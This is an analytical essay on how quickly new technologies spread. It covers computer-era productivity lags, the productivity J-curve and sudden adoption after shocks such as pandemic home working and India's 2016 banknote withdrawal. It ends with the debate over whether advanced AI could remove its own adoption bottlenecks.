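Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in a draft of the same paper, attribute the difference to organisational changes that firms make over several years. In one example, a wholesaler installed a computerised inventory system and then restructured how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9% per quarter. Total inventory hardly changed because the firm used the improvement to carry more products, so measuring only the size of the inventory would have shown no benefit.

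Measurement error could explain part of the increase over time. Errors in counting a firm's computers can be larger than the true change over one year, but they matter less over seven years, when the true change is larger. The estimated return would then rise with the length of the period even if firms got the full benefit immediately. Well-managed firms may also buy more computers and grow faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used several methods to reduce such biases, but they did not assign computers to firms at random. Their results still fit the delays that Bresnahan and Greenstein observed using very different methods.

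Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* concludes that the link between information technology and productivity emerged in firm data well before the national surge. Studies of 60 business units in the early 1980s found no contribution from computers, but by 1995–96 economists had published clearly positive results for about 350 large firms in 1988–92. A forecaster in 1995 could therefore have known that some users were already getting high returns, but not when or whether the whole economy would follow.

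### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how it also distorts productivity figures in the meantime. When a firm builds a factory, statisticians count it as output in the year of construction and as capital afterwards. When a firm spends the same money on training staff and redesigning its procedures, they mostly don't count the result as either, although it too will be useful for years.

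A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It adopts a new technology and assigns ten of them to spend two years redesigning its procedures, giving up $1 million of output a year, or $2 million in total. Suppose the new procedures are worth exactly the $2 million they cost and then earn 25% of that a year, or $500,000.

| Year | Goods produced | Hidden investment | Total output | Measured productivity | True productivity |
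|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | – | $10.0m | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.5m | – | $10.5m | 105 | 100 |

In years one and two, measured productivity is too low because statisticians count all 100 workers but miss what ten of them are making. In year three it is too high because they count the extra $500,000 of goods but not the capital that produced them. Measured productivity falls by 10% and later jumps by 17%, forming a J shape. True productivity never changes in this example, because the extra output is a normal return on the earlier investment. If the firm later spends a steady amount on maintaining its procedures, the two errors stop changing and measured productivity grows at the true rate again.

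To apply this to a whole economy, economists have to estimate the hidden investment, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues do using firms' stock market values. If each extra dollar of computer equipment goes with a three-dollar increase in a firm's market value, they attribute much of the other two dollars to training, procedures and similar assets that investors can see but accountants do not record. In the published version of their paper (2021), they estimate that counting the hidden assets related to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In an earlier version, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004.

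These two figures imply that the correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth after 2004. That is much less than the slowdown, and the correction must also have raised growth in some of the years before 2004, so the J-curve does little to explain why growth fell. The gap was also still widening, so official figures understated growth on average between 2004 and 2017. Some three decades after Solow's remark, the economy as a whole had not yet reached the stage at which hidden investment in computing pays off and official figures overstate growth.

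In the earlier version, the effects for AI were small but growing. More recently, Highfill and Samuels found no clear sign of an initial dip when they compared the sectors that used AI most with other sectors, before and after 2021. In their main estimate, AI use was associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the result was weaker when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. This is weak evidence for or against a J-curve, because the data end in 2023, when only 4.4% of companies reported using AI, and other causes could have helped the same sectors.

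The J-curve is also easy to misuse. Suppose a second firm assigns ten workers to a redesign that turns out to be worthless. Its measured productivity in years one and two is 90, the same as the successful firm's. An optimist can therefore explain any disappointing figure as hidden investment and any good one as the payoff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some economists think the promise of recent technology is unfounded, and low productivity growth fits that view equally well.

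Market values only partly solve this problem. A firm's shares may be worth more than its recorded assets because the firm has built valuable procedures, because it faces little competition, or because investors are too optimistic. During a stock-market bubble, the method would count some of that optimism as capital. A forecaster who used it to judge whether investors are right about AI would then be relying on those investors' opinion.

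The idea can be tested by measuring the hidden investment directly and predicting its payoff in advance. A forecaster who knew that the firm in the table had spent $2 million worth of its workers' time and expected a 25% return would predict $10.5 million of goods in year three. If the firm produced only $10 million, the forecast would be wrong. Attributing the shortfall to further hidden investment would require evidence that workers were still redesigning procedures.

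## Bottlenecks that disappeared quickly

In three cases, use of a technology jumped across a whole country or much of the world, whereas factories and offices reorganised around motors and computers one site at a time. Americans began working and seeing doctors from home in 2020, Indian shops took up mobile payments after the government voided most of the country's cash in 2016, and ports switched to shipping containers from the late 1960s. Each case involved a coordination bottleneck, where one user's gain depends on what others do, although rules and money also mattered.

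### Home working in 2020

*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) reports that Americans worked 0.4% of their paid days at home in 1965, 7.2% in 2019 and 61.5% in May 2020. The share had fallen to 28% by June 2023. It was about 26% in July 2026, according to the same team's monthly online survey (*SWAA September 2026 Updates*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). On these figures, about a third of the increase between 2019 and May 2020 remained in July 2026: (26 − 7.2) / (61.5 − 7.2) = 0.35.

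Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting increase with almost 40 years of growth before the pandemic, but that number depends on the trend used. Based on the 1965 and 2019 figures alone, constant percentage growth would have taken about 24 years to reach 26%, and straight-line growth about 150, so neither would have come close by 2026.

Zoom, cloud file-sharing and collaboration software did not exist in 2000 but were ready for mass use by 2020, by which time the share of adults with broadband at home had risen from zero to more than 70%. Barrero and colleagues suggest that the shift to working from home had not happened sooner because employers lacked information. A single firm could let its staff work at home for a month, but it could not learn how the arrangement would work with its customers and suppliers at home too until the pandemic made everyone try it at once.

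Surveys support this explanation. Most American workers said they were more productive at home than they had expected, and employers planned more home days for workers whose productivity had exceeded their expectations by more. Places with longer and stricter lockdowns also had more home working afterwards. However, people who enjoy working at home have a reason to rate their own productivity highly, and longer lockdowns also gave firms more time to buy equipment and workers more time to form habits. Barrero and colleagues accept that several causes reinforced each other, including a fall in the stigma of working from home.

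Company policy mattered, because employers with similar jobs made different choices. In 2022, 45% of Honda's American job advertisements for engineers allowed some remote work, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and none at Tesla. In 2019, the share was near zero at all four.

The level at which home working has settled is less clear. Barrero and colleagues describe the pattern as stabilising since about 2023, but among workers with a four-year degree the share fell from 34.8% that year to 30.8% in the first part of 2026. Office visits rose by 6% between January and June 2026, according to *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* (Davis, 2026). This rise does not mean a return to the old way of working, because college-educated Americans spend roughly half of their in-office days entirely on video calls or working alone, according to *Remote Work from the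 Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026).

The estimated share of work done from home also depends on the survey. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, argues that online surveys exaggerate it, noting that the government's time-use survey gives 19.8% of days and its main labour survey 14.3% of hours. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, found that the differences shrink greatly when the surveys cover the same groups of people and ask about the same thing, and estimated the share at a quarter of paid days. Working from home clearly rose, because the time-use survey's own figure went from 7.2% in 2019 to 19.8%, nearly three times as high.

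Before 2020, people who forecast a boom in home working had been wrong for decades. Salomon and Mokhtarian (1997), in *Why Don't You Telecommute?*, noted that there were far fewer telecommuters than enthusiasts had predicted, with only 1 to 1.5% of California's workforce doing it on a given day. Forecasts improved once the jump had happened and the question was how much would last:

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected share of days at home after the pandemic |
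|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Firms' own plans | 16.6%, up from 5.5% |
| October 2020 | Survey of 12,500 Americans | 20% |
| January 2021 | Survey of 22,500 Americans | 22%, up from 5% |

The first row comes from the Atlanta Fed's *Firms Expect Working from Home to Triple* (2020), and the others come from two versions of *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2020 and 2021). All three forecasts were too low when compared with the online survey, though the firms' forecast that home working would triple was almost exactly right when compared with the time-use survey. Asking people about their plans worked much better here than extending the old trend or the 61.5% peak, which mostly reflected what people had to do that spring.

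### Telehealth and Medicare's payment rules

In telehealth, a doctor sees a patient by video or telephone. Medicare is the American government's health insurance for older people and some younger people with disabilities. Before March 2020, it paid for telehealth mainly in rural areas or areas short of doctors, and only for established patients and certain types of provider. The government then let patients in any area take part from home, covered new patients, and began paying for more services and some telephone calls.

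CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the share of patients who had at least one telehealth visit in a year, out of all those who received a service that telehealth could have provided. Its decline resembles that of home working:

| Year | Medicare patients using telehealth | Days worked at home, four-year degree | Days worked at home, high school or less |
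|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 48% | 54.5% | 31.4% |
| 2021 | 34% | 40.0% | 23.9% |
| 2022 | 29% | 37.2% | 20.3% |
| 2023 | 25% | 34.8% | 20.1% |
| 2024 | 25% | 33.8% | 20.3% |
| 2025 | 23% | 33.2% | 20.8% |

The number of telehealth users fell from 14.8 million to 6.4 million. An annual count overstates how much of the habit lasted, because one video call in January makes someone a user for the whole year. The quarterly figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare telehealth utilization* fell from 47% in the second quarter of 2020 to 15% two years later, about a third of the peak. The annual figure fell from 48% to 29%, which is 60% of the peak.

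In 2020, patients wanted to avoid clinics just as Medicare began to pay for remote visits. Fear of infection later faded, but the payment rules stayed loose. The level of remote visits since 2023 is therefore a better guide to the rules' effect than the peak, although doctors and patients had also gained experience by then.

The obstacle may also return, because Congress has only suspended the old rules, currently until the end of 2027. CAHPR's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk of Expiration*, a brief from a research centre at Brown University, describes how short extensions forced providers to plan staff and equipment in case payment stopped at short notice. DecisionHealth's *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* suggests that this uncertainty and a 43-day government shutdown may explain the dip in 2025. Providers who expect the old rules to return have less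 reason to invest, so removing an obstacle temporarily may raise use less than removing it permanently.

A forecaster in 2019 could have found the obstacle to virtual doctor's visits in Medicare's rules, but could not have predicted when the government would lift those rules without predicting the pandemic. By May 2020, the Atlanta Fed was suggesting virtual visits as one reason health care firms expected more remote work to last, but it did not quantify the visits.

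### India's banknote withdrawal

On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India's two largest banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit the old notes at a bank, but the central bank had not printed enough new ones because it had kept the plan secret. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November and was back to normal by about February. During the shortage, people could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically.

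In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used this episode to test whether a temporary shock can have lasting effects. They obtained weekly records from the country's largest provider of mobile wallets, apps that let customers pay shops by phone. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account, which were both common, and small shops paid no fees, so cost was a minor obstacle. The larger obstacle was that shops gained little from the wallet until customers used it, and customers gained little until shops accepted it.

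Their model compares a shop's profit from the two ways of taking payment:

profit with cash = M

profit with the wallet = Mₑ + C × X

Here M depends on how much cash people have, Mₑ is what a shop earns with the wallet if no other shop uses it, X is the share of shops that use it, and C is the strength of the benefit from other users. In an example with the same proportions as one of the paper's numerical examples, a shop normally earns 100 with cash and 97 + 6X with the wallet. The shop prefers cash if no other shop has the wallet (100 versus 97) and prefers the wallet if every other shop has it (103 versus 100). The tipping point is X = 50%, where the shop earns the same with either.

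A severe cash shortage makes the wallet better than cash for every shop, but shops take time to switch. If 60% have joined by the time cash returns, a shop using the wallet earns 100.6, and the remaining shops keep joining. If only 30% have joined, it earns 98.8, and shops gradually return to cash. In the full model, shops also consider how many others will join later, so the tipping point also depends on their expectations.

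The model predicts that after the shortage ends, the number of users will stay higher, new shops will keep joining at a faster rate, and the effect will last longer where more shops used the wallet to begin with. The prediction about new shops is the most useful for testing the theory. A shop may keep the wallet because it has already set it up, but that would not explain why other shops continue to join once cash is plentiful.

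Nationally, transactions rose by more than 150% in the first week and then roughly doubled every week for a month. They dipped slightly in early February and then grew again. But the government also promoted electronic payments after the withdrawal, so Crouzet and colleagues compared districts to isolate the effect of the cash shortage. In each district, certain bank branches, called currency chests, receive new notes from the central bank and distribute them. Districts where banks with currency chests held a small share of deposits ran shorter of cash. The researchers measured how much each district's wallet use changed after November 2016, relative to other districts in the same month, adjusting for population, bank deposits, access to banking and the share of people in rural areas.

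Districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had 20% more shops on the platform and 55% more money passing through it. More exposed districts also continued to add more new shops each month than less exposed ones through the spring of 2017, as the model predicts. A local boom is unlikely to explain these results, because households in the more exposed districts temporarily spent less.

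The researchers then estimated their model from the difference between the short-run and later responses, and calculated that adoption would have been 45% lower if shops had not benefited from each other's use. This estimate depends more on the model than the district comparisons do. It implies that more than half of the response would have happened without that benefit, so coordination was an important bottleneck but did not explain the whole response.

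The company's records end in June 2017. Central bank figures show that mobile wallet transactions kept growing quickly until at least the end of 2019, but by then other causes had contributed, including new competitors. Nobody outside the government could have forecast the date of the shock, because the government deliberately kept it secret.

### Container shipping

The bottleneck for container shipping took longer to disappear. In 1956 the American businessman Malcolm McLean sent a converted tanker carrying 58 truck trailers from Newark to Houston. In the 1960s the Port of New York Authority estimated that shipping beer from Newark to Miami would cost $4 a ton the traditional way, with dockers loading separate packages into the hold, and 25 cents a ton by container. Yet until 1965 only the United States and Australia used containers, and only for domestic trade.

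One obstacle to containerization was that shipping lines used incompatible boxes. Sea-Land's were 35 feet long and Matson's 24, with different corner fittings, so a firm that dealt with both could not interchange them. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2014) dates the approval of an international standard to 1967, after six years of negotiations. *The Dawn of Containerization* (The Geography of Transport Systems) dates the agreement on 20-foot and 40-foot boxes to 1968 and the beginnings of a global system to 1970. Container services across the Atlantic had already started in 1966, so the first international routes did not strictly need the standard, although shipping lines may have been counting on its approval.

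Standard shipping containers were of little use without ports that could handle them. Those ports needed special cranes, deep water, a lot of open space, and good road and rail links. American shipowners, terminal operators and port agencies spent $7.5 billion on ships, containers and facilities between 1968 and 1973. Governments carried the risk at nearly all the major container ports of the period, and dockworkers' unions around the world resisted a system that needed far fewer workers.

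Rua recorded when each of 145 countries built its first container port. Half had one within 20 years of the first voyage, and almost 90% by 1983. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimate that trucks took 35 years to reach half of the countries in their sample, air freight 42, cars 44 and freight railways 79. The comparison somewhat favors containers, because a single port is enough for a country to count as an adopter. However, no country in Rua's sample gave up containers after adopting them.

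Apart from the first adopters, most countries built a container port only after countries accounting for over 60% of their trade had done so. Colombia, India, Nigeria and several other fairly poor countries had one before 1971, and all of them traded heavily with early adopters. A container port became more valuable as more of its trading partners could receive containers, much as a digital wallet became more valuable to an Indian shop as others joined.

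Use inside those countries grew much more slowly. The share of suitable cargo that travelled in containers began to rise quickly only after half of the countries had a container port. Many exporters could not fill a whole container, and shipping lines did not offer to combine smaller loads until the 1980s. Exporters also had to change how they managed stock and deliveries, so part of the bottleneck was organisational and disappeared firm by firm.

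A forecaster in 1965 had better information about containers than anyone had about the Indian banknotes, because talks on a container standard had been going on for years. But a forecaster who used the number of countries with container ports to measure container trade would have expected the effects much too early.

### What the fast cases had in common

Adoption jumped most clearly where the technology was already mature, people had nearly everything else they needed to use it, and one event changed many users' behaviour at once. Zoom and broadband predated the pandemic, and Indian shopkeepers already had phones and bank accounts. Container ships were also mature, but their users still lacked other things they needed, which fits the slow growth in their use.

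The Indian cash shortage also gave people a reason to use debit and credit cards, which were already mature, but it brought in few new card users. Crouzet and colleagues found no clear rise in the number of new cards in November or December 2016. People who already had debit cards used them more, and that increase lasted. Unlike the wallet, cards required shops to buy a terminal and pay transaction fees. The researchers suggest that the cost of terminals could explain the difference.

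| Case | Mature technology | Complements in place | One event moved many users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home working | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large jump, about a third of which lasted |
| Telehealth | Yes | Mostly, once Medicare paid | Yes | Large jump, partly lasting |
| Indian mobile wallets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large jump, then further growth |
| Containers | Yes | No, ports had to follow | Partly, through the standard | Fast spread of ports, slow growth in use |
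| New payment cards in India | Yes | No, shops needed terminals | Yes | No clear rise |

Even where all three conditions hold, a shock may be too short to have a lasting effect. Crouzet and colleagues found a stronger response, both at first and later, in districts close to cities where many shops already used the wallet. In their model, a brief shock is unlikely to change adoption permanently where almost nobody uses the technology, because cash returns before the district reaches its tipping point. They estimate that a shortage about half as severe but twice as persistent would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and spread it more evenly. The length of the shock may also partly explain why home working lasted, since the pandemic kept people at home for much longer than two months.

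These conditions come mostly from cases chosen because adoption jumped, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often adoption will jump. Suppose 40 mature technologies have their complements in place when a shock arrives, and three take off. Someone who studies only those three will find that every success met the conditions, but under 8% of the technologies that met them took off. Maturity is also easier to recognise in hindsight. Enthusiasts in the 1990s thought telecommuting was ready, but most of the software that made it practical in 2020 did not exist yet.

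The Indian study avoids part of this problem because it includes districts where little happened. Crouzet and colleagues divided the districts into five groups by exposure to the cash shortage, and only the two most exposed groups clearly adopted more than the least exposed one. The two groups in between also ran short of cash, but the shortage had no detectable effect on their adoption.

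## Would advanced AI remove its own adoption bottlenecks?

Outside events removed the obstacles to home working in 2020 and to Indian mobile wallets in 2016. AI might not need such an event. Much of firms' difficulty in using AI comes from a shortage of skilled labor for tasks such as connecting software and redesigning procedures, and a sufficiently capable AI could do those tasks itself. The slow spread of current AI would then be a poor guide to how fast later systems will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree and expect even very capable AI to take decades to change the economy.

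### The argument in five premises

Several writers have contributed to the argument for a sudden jump. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Most of the cost and delay of adopting AI comes from skilled work.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do that work.
3. It could use the software, documents and instructions that firms already have for people, so firms would not need to rebuild anything first.
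4. The most eager adopters set the pace, because others have to follow them or lose out.
5. Adoption therefore jumps once AI's ability passes a threshold.

Suppose a wholesaler could save $200,000 a year by automating its order desk. Integration would cost $1 million, of which $800,000 would pay engineers and analysts and $200,000 would cover managers' time and legal review. The owner wants the money back within two years, so the wholesaler does not adopt. If AI can do the engineers' and analysts' work for a tenth of the price, integration costs $280,000 and pays for itself in about 17 months. Other firms with the same costs and two-year requirement would then adopt if they could save at least $140,000 a year, instead of $500,000.

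If part of the delay is waiting rather than work, the delay shrinks less than the cost. Suppose integration takes ten months of technical work followed by five months of waiting for approvals. AI that does the technical work ten times faster cuts the total from 15 months to six. A further tenfold speed-up would save less than one more month.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known prediction of this kind in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4, then a leading model, to a bright new employee who is five minutes into the job and has read none of the company's documents. He predicted that three improvements would turn such a model into a drop-in AI worker, which could join a firm like a remote employee, with little custom integration. The model would have to absorb the firm's background information,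 work on a project for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as people do.

Weaker models would need a lot of tedious integration, and Aschenbrenner thought this might well take longer than the three improvements. If a firm needs six years to build chatbots into its work and drop-in workers arrive in year three, it can go straight from a half-finished chatbot project to automating whole jobs. Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom" and thought the jump in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous". The jump will be smaller if firms finish integrating the weaker models first, as they would if drop-in workers took 15 years to arrive.

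The sceptics have conceded more about AI's ability to handle long projects than about any other improvement. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted mounting evidence that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. AI's ability to learn how a particular firm works is more disputed.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects to comparing advanced AI with earlier technologies. Motors and computers took decades to integrate, but skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy almost at once. Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could do whatever those immigrants do. In the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes compares AGI to a growing population, which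 raises both supply of and demand for nearly every product.

The comparison with immigrants points to a real difference between AI and earlier technologies such as the electric motor, since an AI worker could ask people how a factory works. But immigrants who quickly reach senior jobs are exceptional, and a foreign-trained surgeon usually needs a local licence before operating. Immigrants can also sign contracts, hold licences and be sued, so a firm that hires one can rely on existing rules about who is responsible for what. Those rules may not cover an AI worker.

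### Patel's inference from slow adoption

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses Byrnes's comparison to draw a conclusion about current AI. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that slow adoption shows that models lack abilities, and that people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for them. The reasoning has this form:

- If AI had the abilities of human knowledge workers, firms would adopt it very quickly.
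- Outside coding, firms have not adopted it widely or got much value from it.
- Therefore AI still lacks those abilities.

Patel supports the first step by comparing adopting AI with hiring people. An AI worker could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and immediately acquire what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but with AI they could start another copy of a model they had already tested. Since firms hire people all the time despite the cost and risk, Patel expects them to take on capable AI even more readily.

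Patel thinks the main missing ability is continual learning, which means picking up skills on the job from experience and feedback. At a dinner Patel describes, a biologist mentioned having to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that nobody would find it worthwhile to build one training process for the way a single lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task. A human assistant learns hundreds of such tasks without any special process. Svanberg and colleagues also estimated that customisation made most computer-vision systems too expensive for a single firm.

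Patel is pessimistic about current models, but his view implies fast diffusion later, because a system that learned as people do would spare each firm most of the cost of customising it, and copies could share what they learned.

Patel expects continual learning to develop gradually, with a first version in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later. Models' ability to learn from examples in their instructions developed the same way. GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020, and developers have been improving it ever since. Competitors would copy each advance. By 2030, Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. Adoption could therefore rise quickly at each stage, but forecasters would have years of visible progress as warning.

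Patel's first step, the disputed one, determines how much slow adoption reveals about ability. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 50% chance that current models have the abilities firms need, and is certain that models without them would spread slowly. If capable models had only a 10% chance of spreading slowly, seeing slow adoption should lower the forecaster's estimate to 9%. If that chance were 90%, the estimate should fall only to 47%. Someone who already agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor will therefore learn almost nothing about AI's abilities from slow adoption.

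Patel also offers evidence that doesn't depend on adoption. AI companies spend heavily on training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. That would be largely pointless if the companies expected models to learn such skills on the job soon. Patel accepts that teaching common tools once, before release, can be efficient, but thinks this would not cover the many skills specific to individual companies.

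### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that several "speed limits" would slow AI's economic effects even if its methods improved very quickly. One is safety in high-stakes uses. They listed about 50 applications in which software predicts something about a person, such as the risk of committing a crime, and found that most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to detect in advance. For example, the health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the internal tests it could rely on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

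Some learning also requires real-world deployment. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through repeated cycles of driving, collecting data and updating the software. This took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar cycles in other industries, and sometimes in individual organisations, because much of what workers know is not written down.

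Organisations also need time to change how they work, as factories did when they electrified. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. But some obstacles can disappear quickly. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that selected the right model automatically, because the product's design had held users back more than their need for time to adapt.

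Law and liability are harder to change through product design. Medical devices need approval, the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, and doctors must follow professional codes and can face malpractice claims. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

In their 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify their central claim that many limits lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They add that many of these limits *should* lie outside, and they describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, so their forecast depends partly on people choosing to keep the limits. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds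 a better one.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued again that AI will affect jobs slowly, but they did not extend the argument to misuse, because an attacker can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A forecast that AI will affect jobs slowly is therefore no reason to expect AI-assisted crime to grow slowly.

Some of these speed limits also reflect abilities that AI lacked. The sepsis tool was inaccurate, and the early self-driving cars could not drive safely enough. Patel could accept both as examples of AI that was not yet good enough to adopt. The remaining disagreement is about what would happen once AI was reliable and could learn unwritten knowledge, so that the only limits left were external to the AI.

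### Which bottlenecks are work that AI could do

The first two premises are most convincing for bottlenecks that consist of work and least convincing for those that depend on someone's consent or on building physical things.

| Bottleneck | What capable AI could do | What could still hold back adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Software and procedures | Write code, document exceptions, test new procedures | Managers and staff disagree about who should do what |
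| Data | Learn from fewer examples | Firms refuse access |
| Trust | Check work, including that of other AI systems | Nobody accepts responsibility for mistakes |
| Permission | Prepare applications and evidence | Legislators, regulators or courts say no |
| Physical capital | Design and control machines | Machines take time, materials and money to build |

A lot of integration is software work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models do not remove the need to build applications, noting that a social media site's recommendation system can need around a million lines of code in addition to its AI models. But Patel thinks coding is the one area where AI already provides a lot of value, so the example also supports the idea that AI could reduce this bottleneck itself.

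AI companies are paying people to do integration work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to fit its models to their needs. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) found from a survey of British firms that they can't simply use AI off the shelf. Both examples support the first premise, that adoption requires skilled work, but they describe current AI and don't show how much of that work a more capable system could do.

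Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having AI do this work would remove the main obstacles. They argue that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the easy parts of a process, and that AI mostly speeds up similar parts. The remaining parts often depend on regulation or other outside constraints. In the wholesaler's case, the five months of approvals would become the main delay. How common such cases are has to be measured, and probably differs a lot between hospitals and advertising agencies.

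Trusting AI output depends partly on the work of checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, argues that once machines can do most tasks, people's benefit from them will depend on how well people monitor and verify what the machines do. Suppose AI drafts 500 contracts a day and a lawyer can check 50. If the lawyer has to read every contract, the firm can use only 50 a day. The firm can use all 500 if the lawyer reads only a random 5% and another 5% that the system flags as doubtful.

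Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring a person to approve every AI decision, because this removes much of the benefit of automation. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones. If those methods work, they will ease one of the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption. A firm using these systems would still need someone to be liable for a bad contract. An AI company or insurer could accept that liability for a fee, but only if it could estimate how often the system fails.

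Permission is harder for AI to supply. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in mid-2025. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* suggests that AI companies with superintelligent systems could use them to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. AI could help draft rules and prepare evidence, but a two-year clinical trial still takes two years unless the regulator accepts a shorter one, and people who oppose a change can use AI too. Aschenbrenner also accepted that regulation or society's choices could slow adoption in medicine and law.

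Physical work needs machines as well as intelligence. Patel regards robotics mainly as a software problem, because people can do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots after little practice. Better AI could therefore make existing robots much more useful within months, but further gains would depend on how fast factories could build more robots. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, but expects AI to help overcome them. In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on as computing power expands, but this long-run result doesn't show when that would happen.

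### Whether AI could learn a firm's work

The third premise is that AI could learn a job from what firms already give human employees. New employees rarely learn from written instructions alone. They also watch colleagues, ask questions and make mistakes. AI would therefore need access to similar experience and the ability to learn from a small amount of it.

The AI Futures Project treats the second requirement as a technical problem with no fixed minimum. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive does not inherently require a huge amount of driving data. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI will soon learn as efficiently, because teenagers have already spent more than a decade learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

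Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides future AI progress into three phases. AI first becomes as good as people at AI research, then rapidly improves its own software inside data centres, and finally learns the many jobs in the rest of the economy. At the start of the third phase, it would be very good at AI research but lack data about most other jobs. Forethought calls this a lack of data coverage, which it distinguishes from having too little data of a familiar kind or data of poor quality.

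Forethought expects the second phase to produce learning methods at least as efficient as people's. It argues that a training method can work in very different areas, even though the models it produces often do badly outside their training. A model trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced models that mastered each game. Developers could test new methods on unfamiliar software, such as specialised accounting programs, before trying them in workplaces.

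AI would then need much less data about each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be enough for routine work, but rare and seasonal tasks would take longer to observe, however many people took part. For example, 1,000 accountants who recorded from May to August might not capture a single December year-end closing.

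Firms may also refuse to share their data. A company whose advantage comes from its own methods has good reason to fear that an AI company will pass them on to competitors. Forethought suggests that the AI company could either pay more for the data than the firm could ever earn by keeping it secret, or train a separate AI that only that firm may use. Separate AIs are easier for firms to accept, but this approach is slower because each AI learns from only one firm's experience. Forethought acknowledges that firms may not trust such agreements, employees may resist their own replacement, and laws may restrict the use of customer data. It still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the rapid phase of software improvement.

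This estimate assumes that the rapid phase happens. AI research has to be automated first, and Forethought considers it plausible that data shortages will delay that. The estimate also covers only when AI could learn the work. A firm might spend that year teaching an AI its procedures and then need more time to settle contracts, liability and job losses before handing the work over.

Patel and some of his readers disagree about whether AI could speed up progress on this kind of learning before it learns well itself. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning ability would discover how to give AI that ability. A reader replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that they would only have to speed up ordinary research, for example by writing all the code and analysing experiments. Ten years of remaining research would take two if AI made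 it five times faster. Forethought is closer to the reader's view, since it expects AI to match people at research while still learning less efficiently than they do. Patel's five to ten years of warning could then be much shorter, even if each advance came gradually.

### Whether eager adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project's main objection to the safety argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters. A sepsis tool had to pass through hospital committees, contracts and training sessions, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and notes that people in many occupations use AI even when their employers forbid it.

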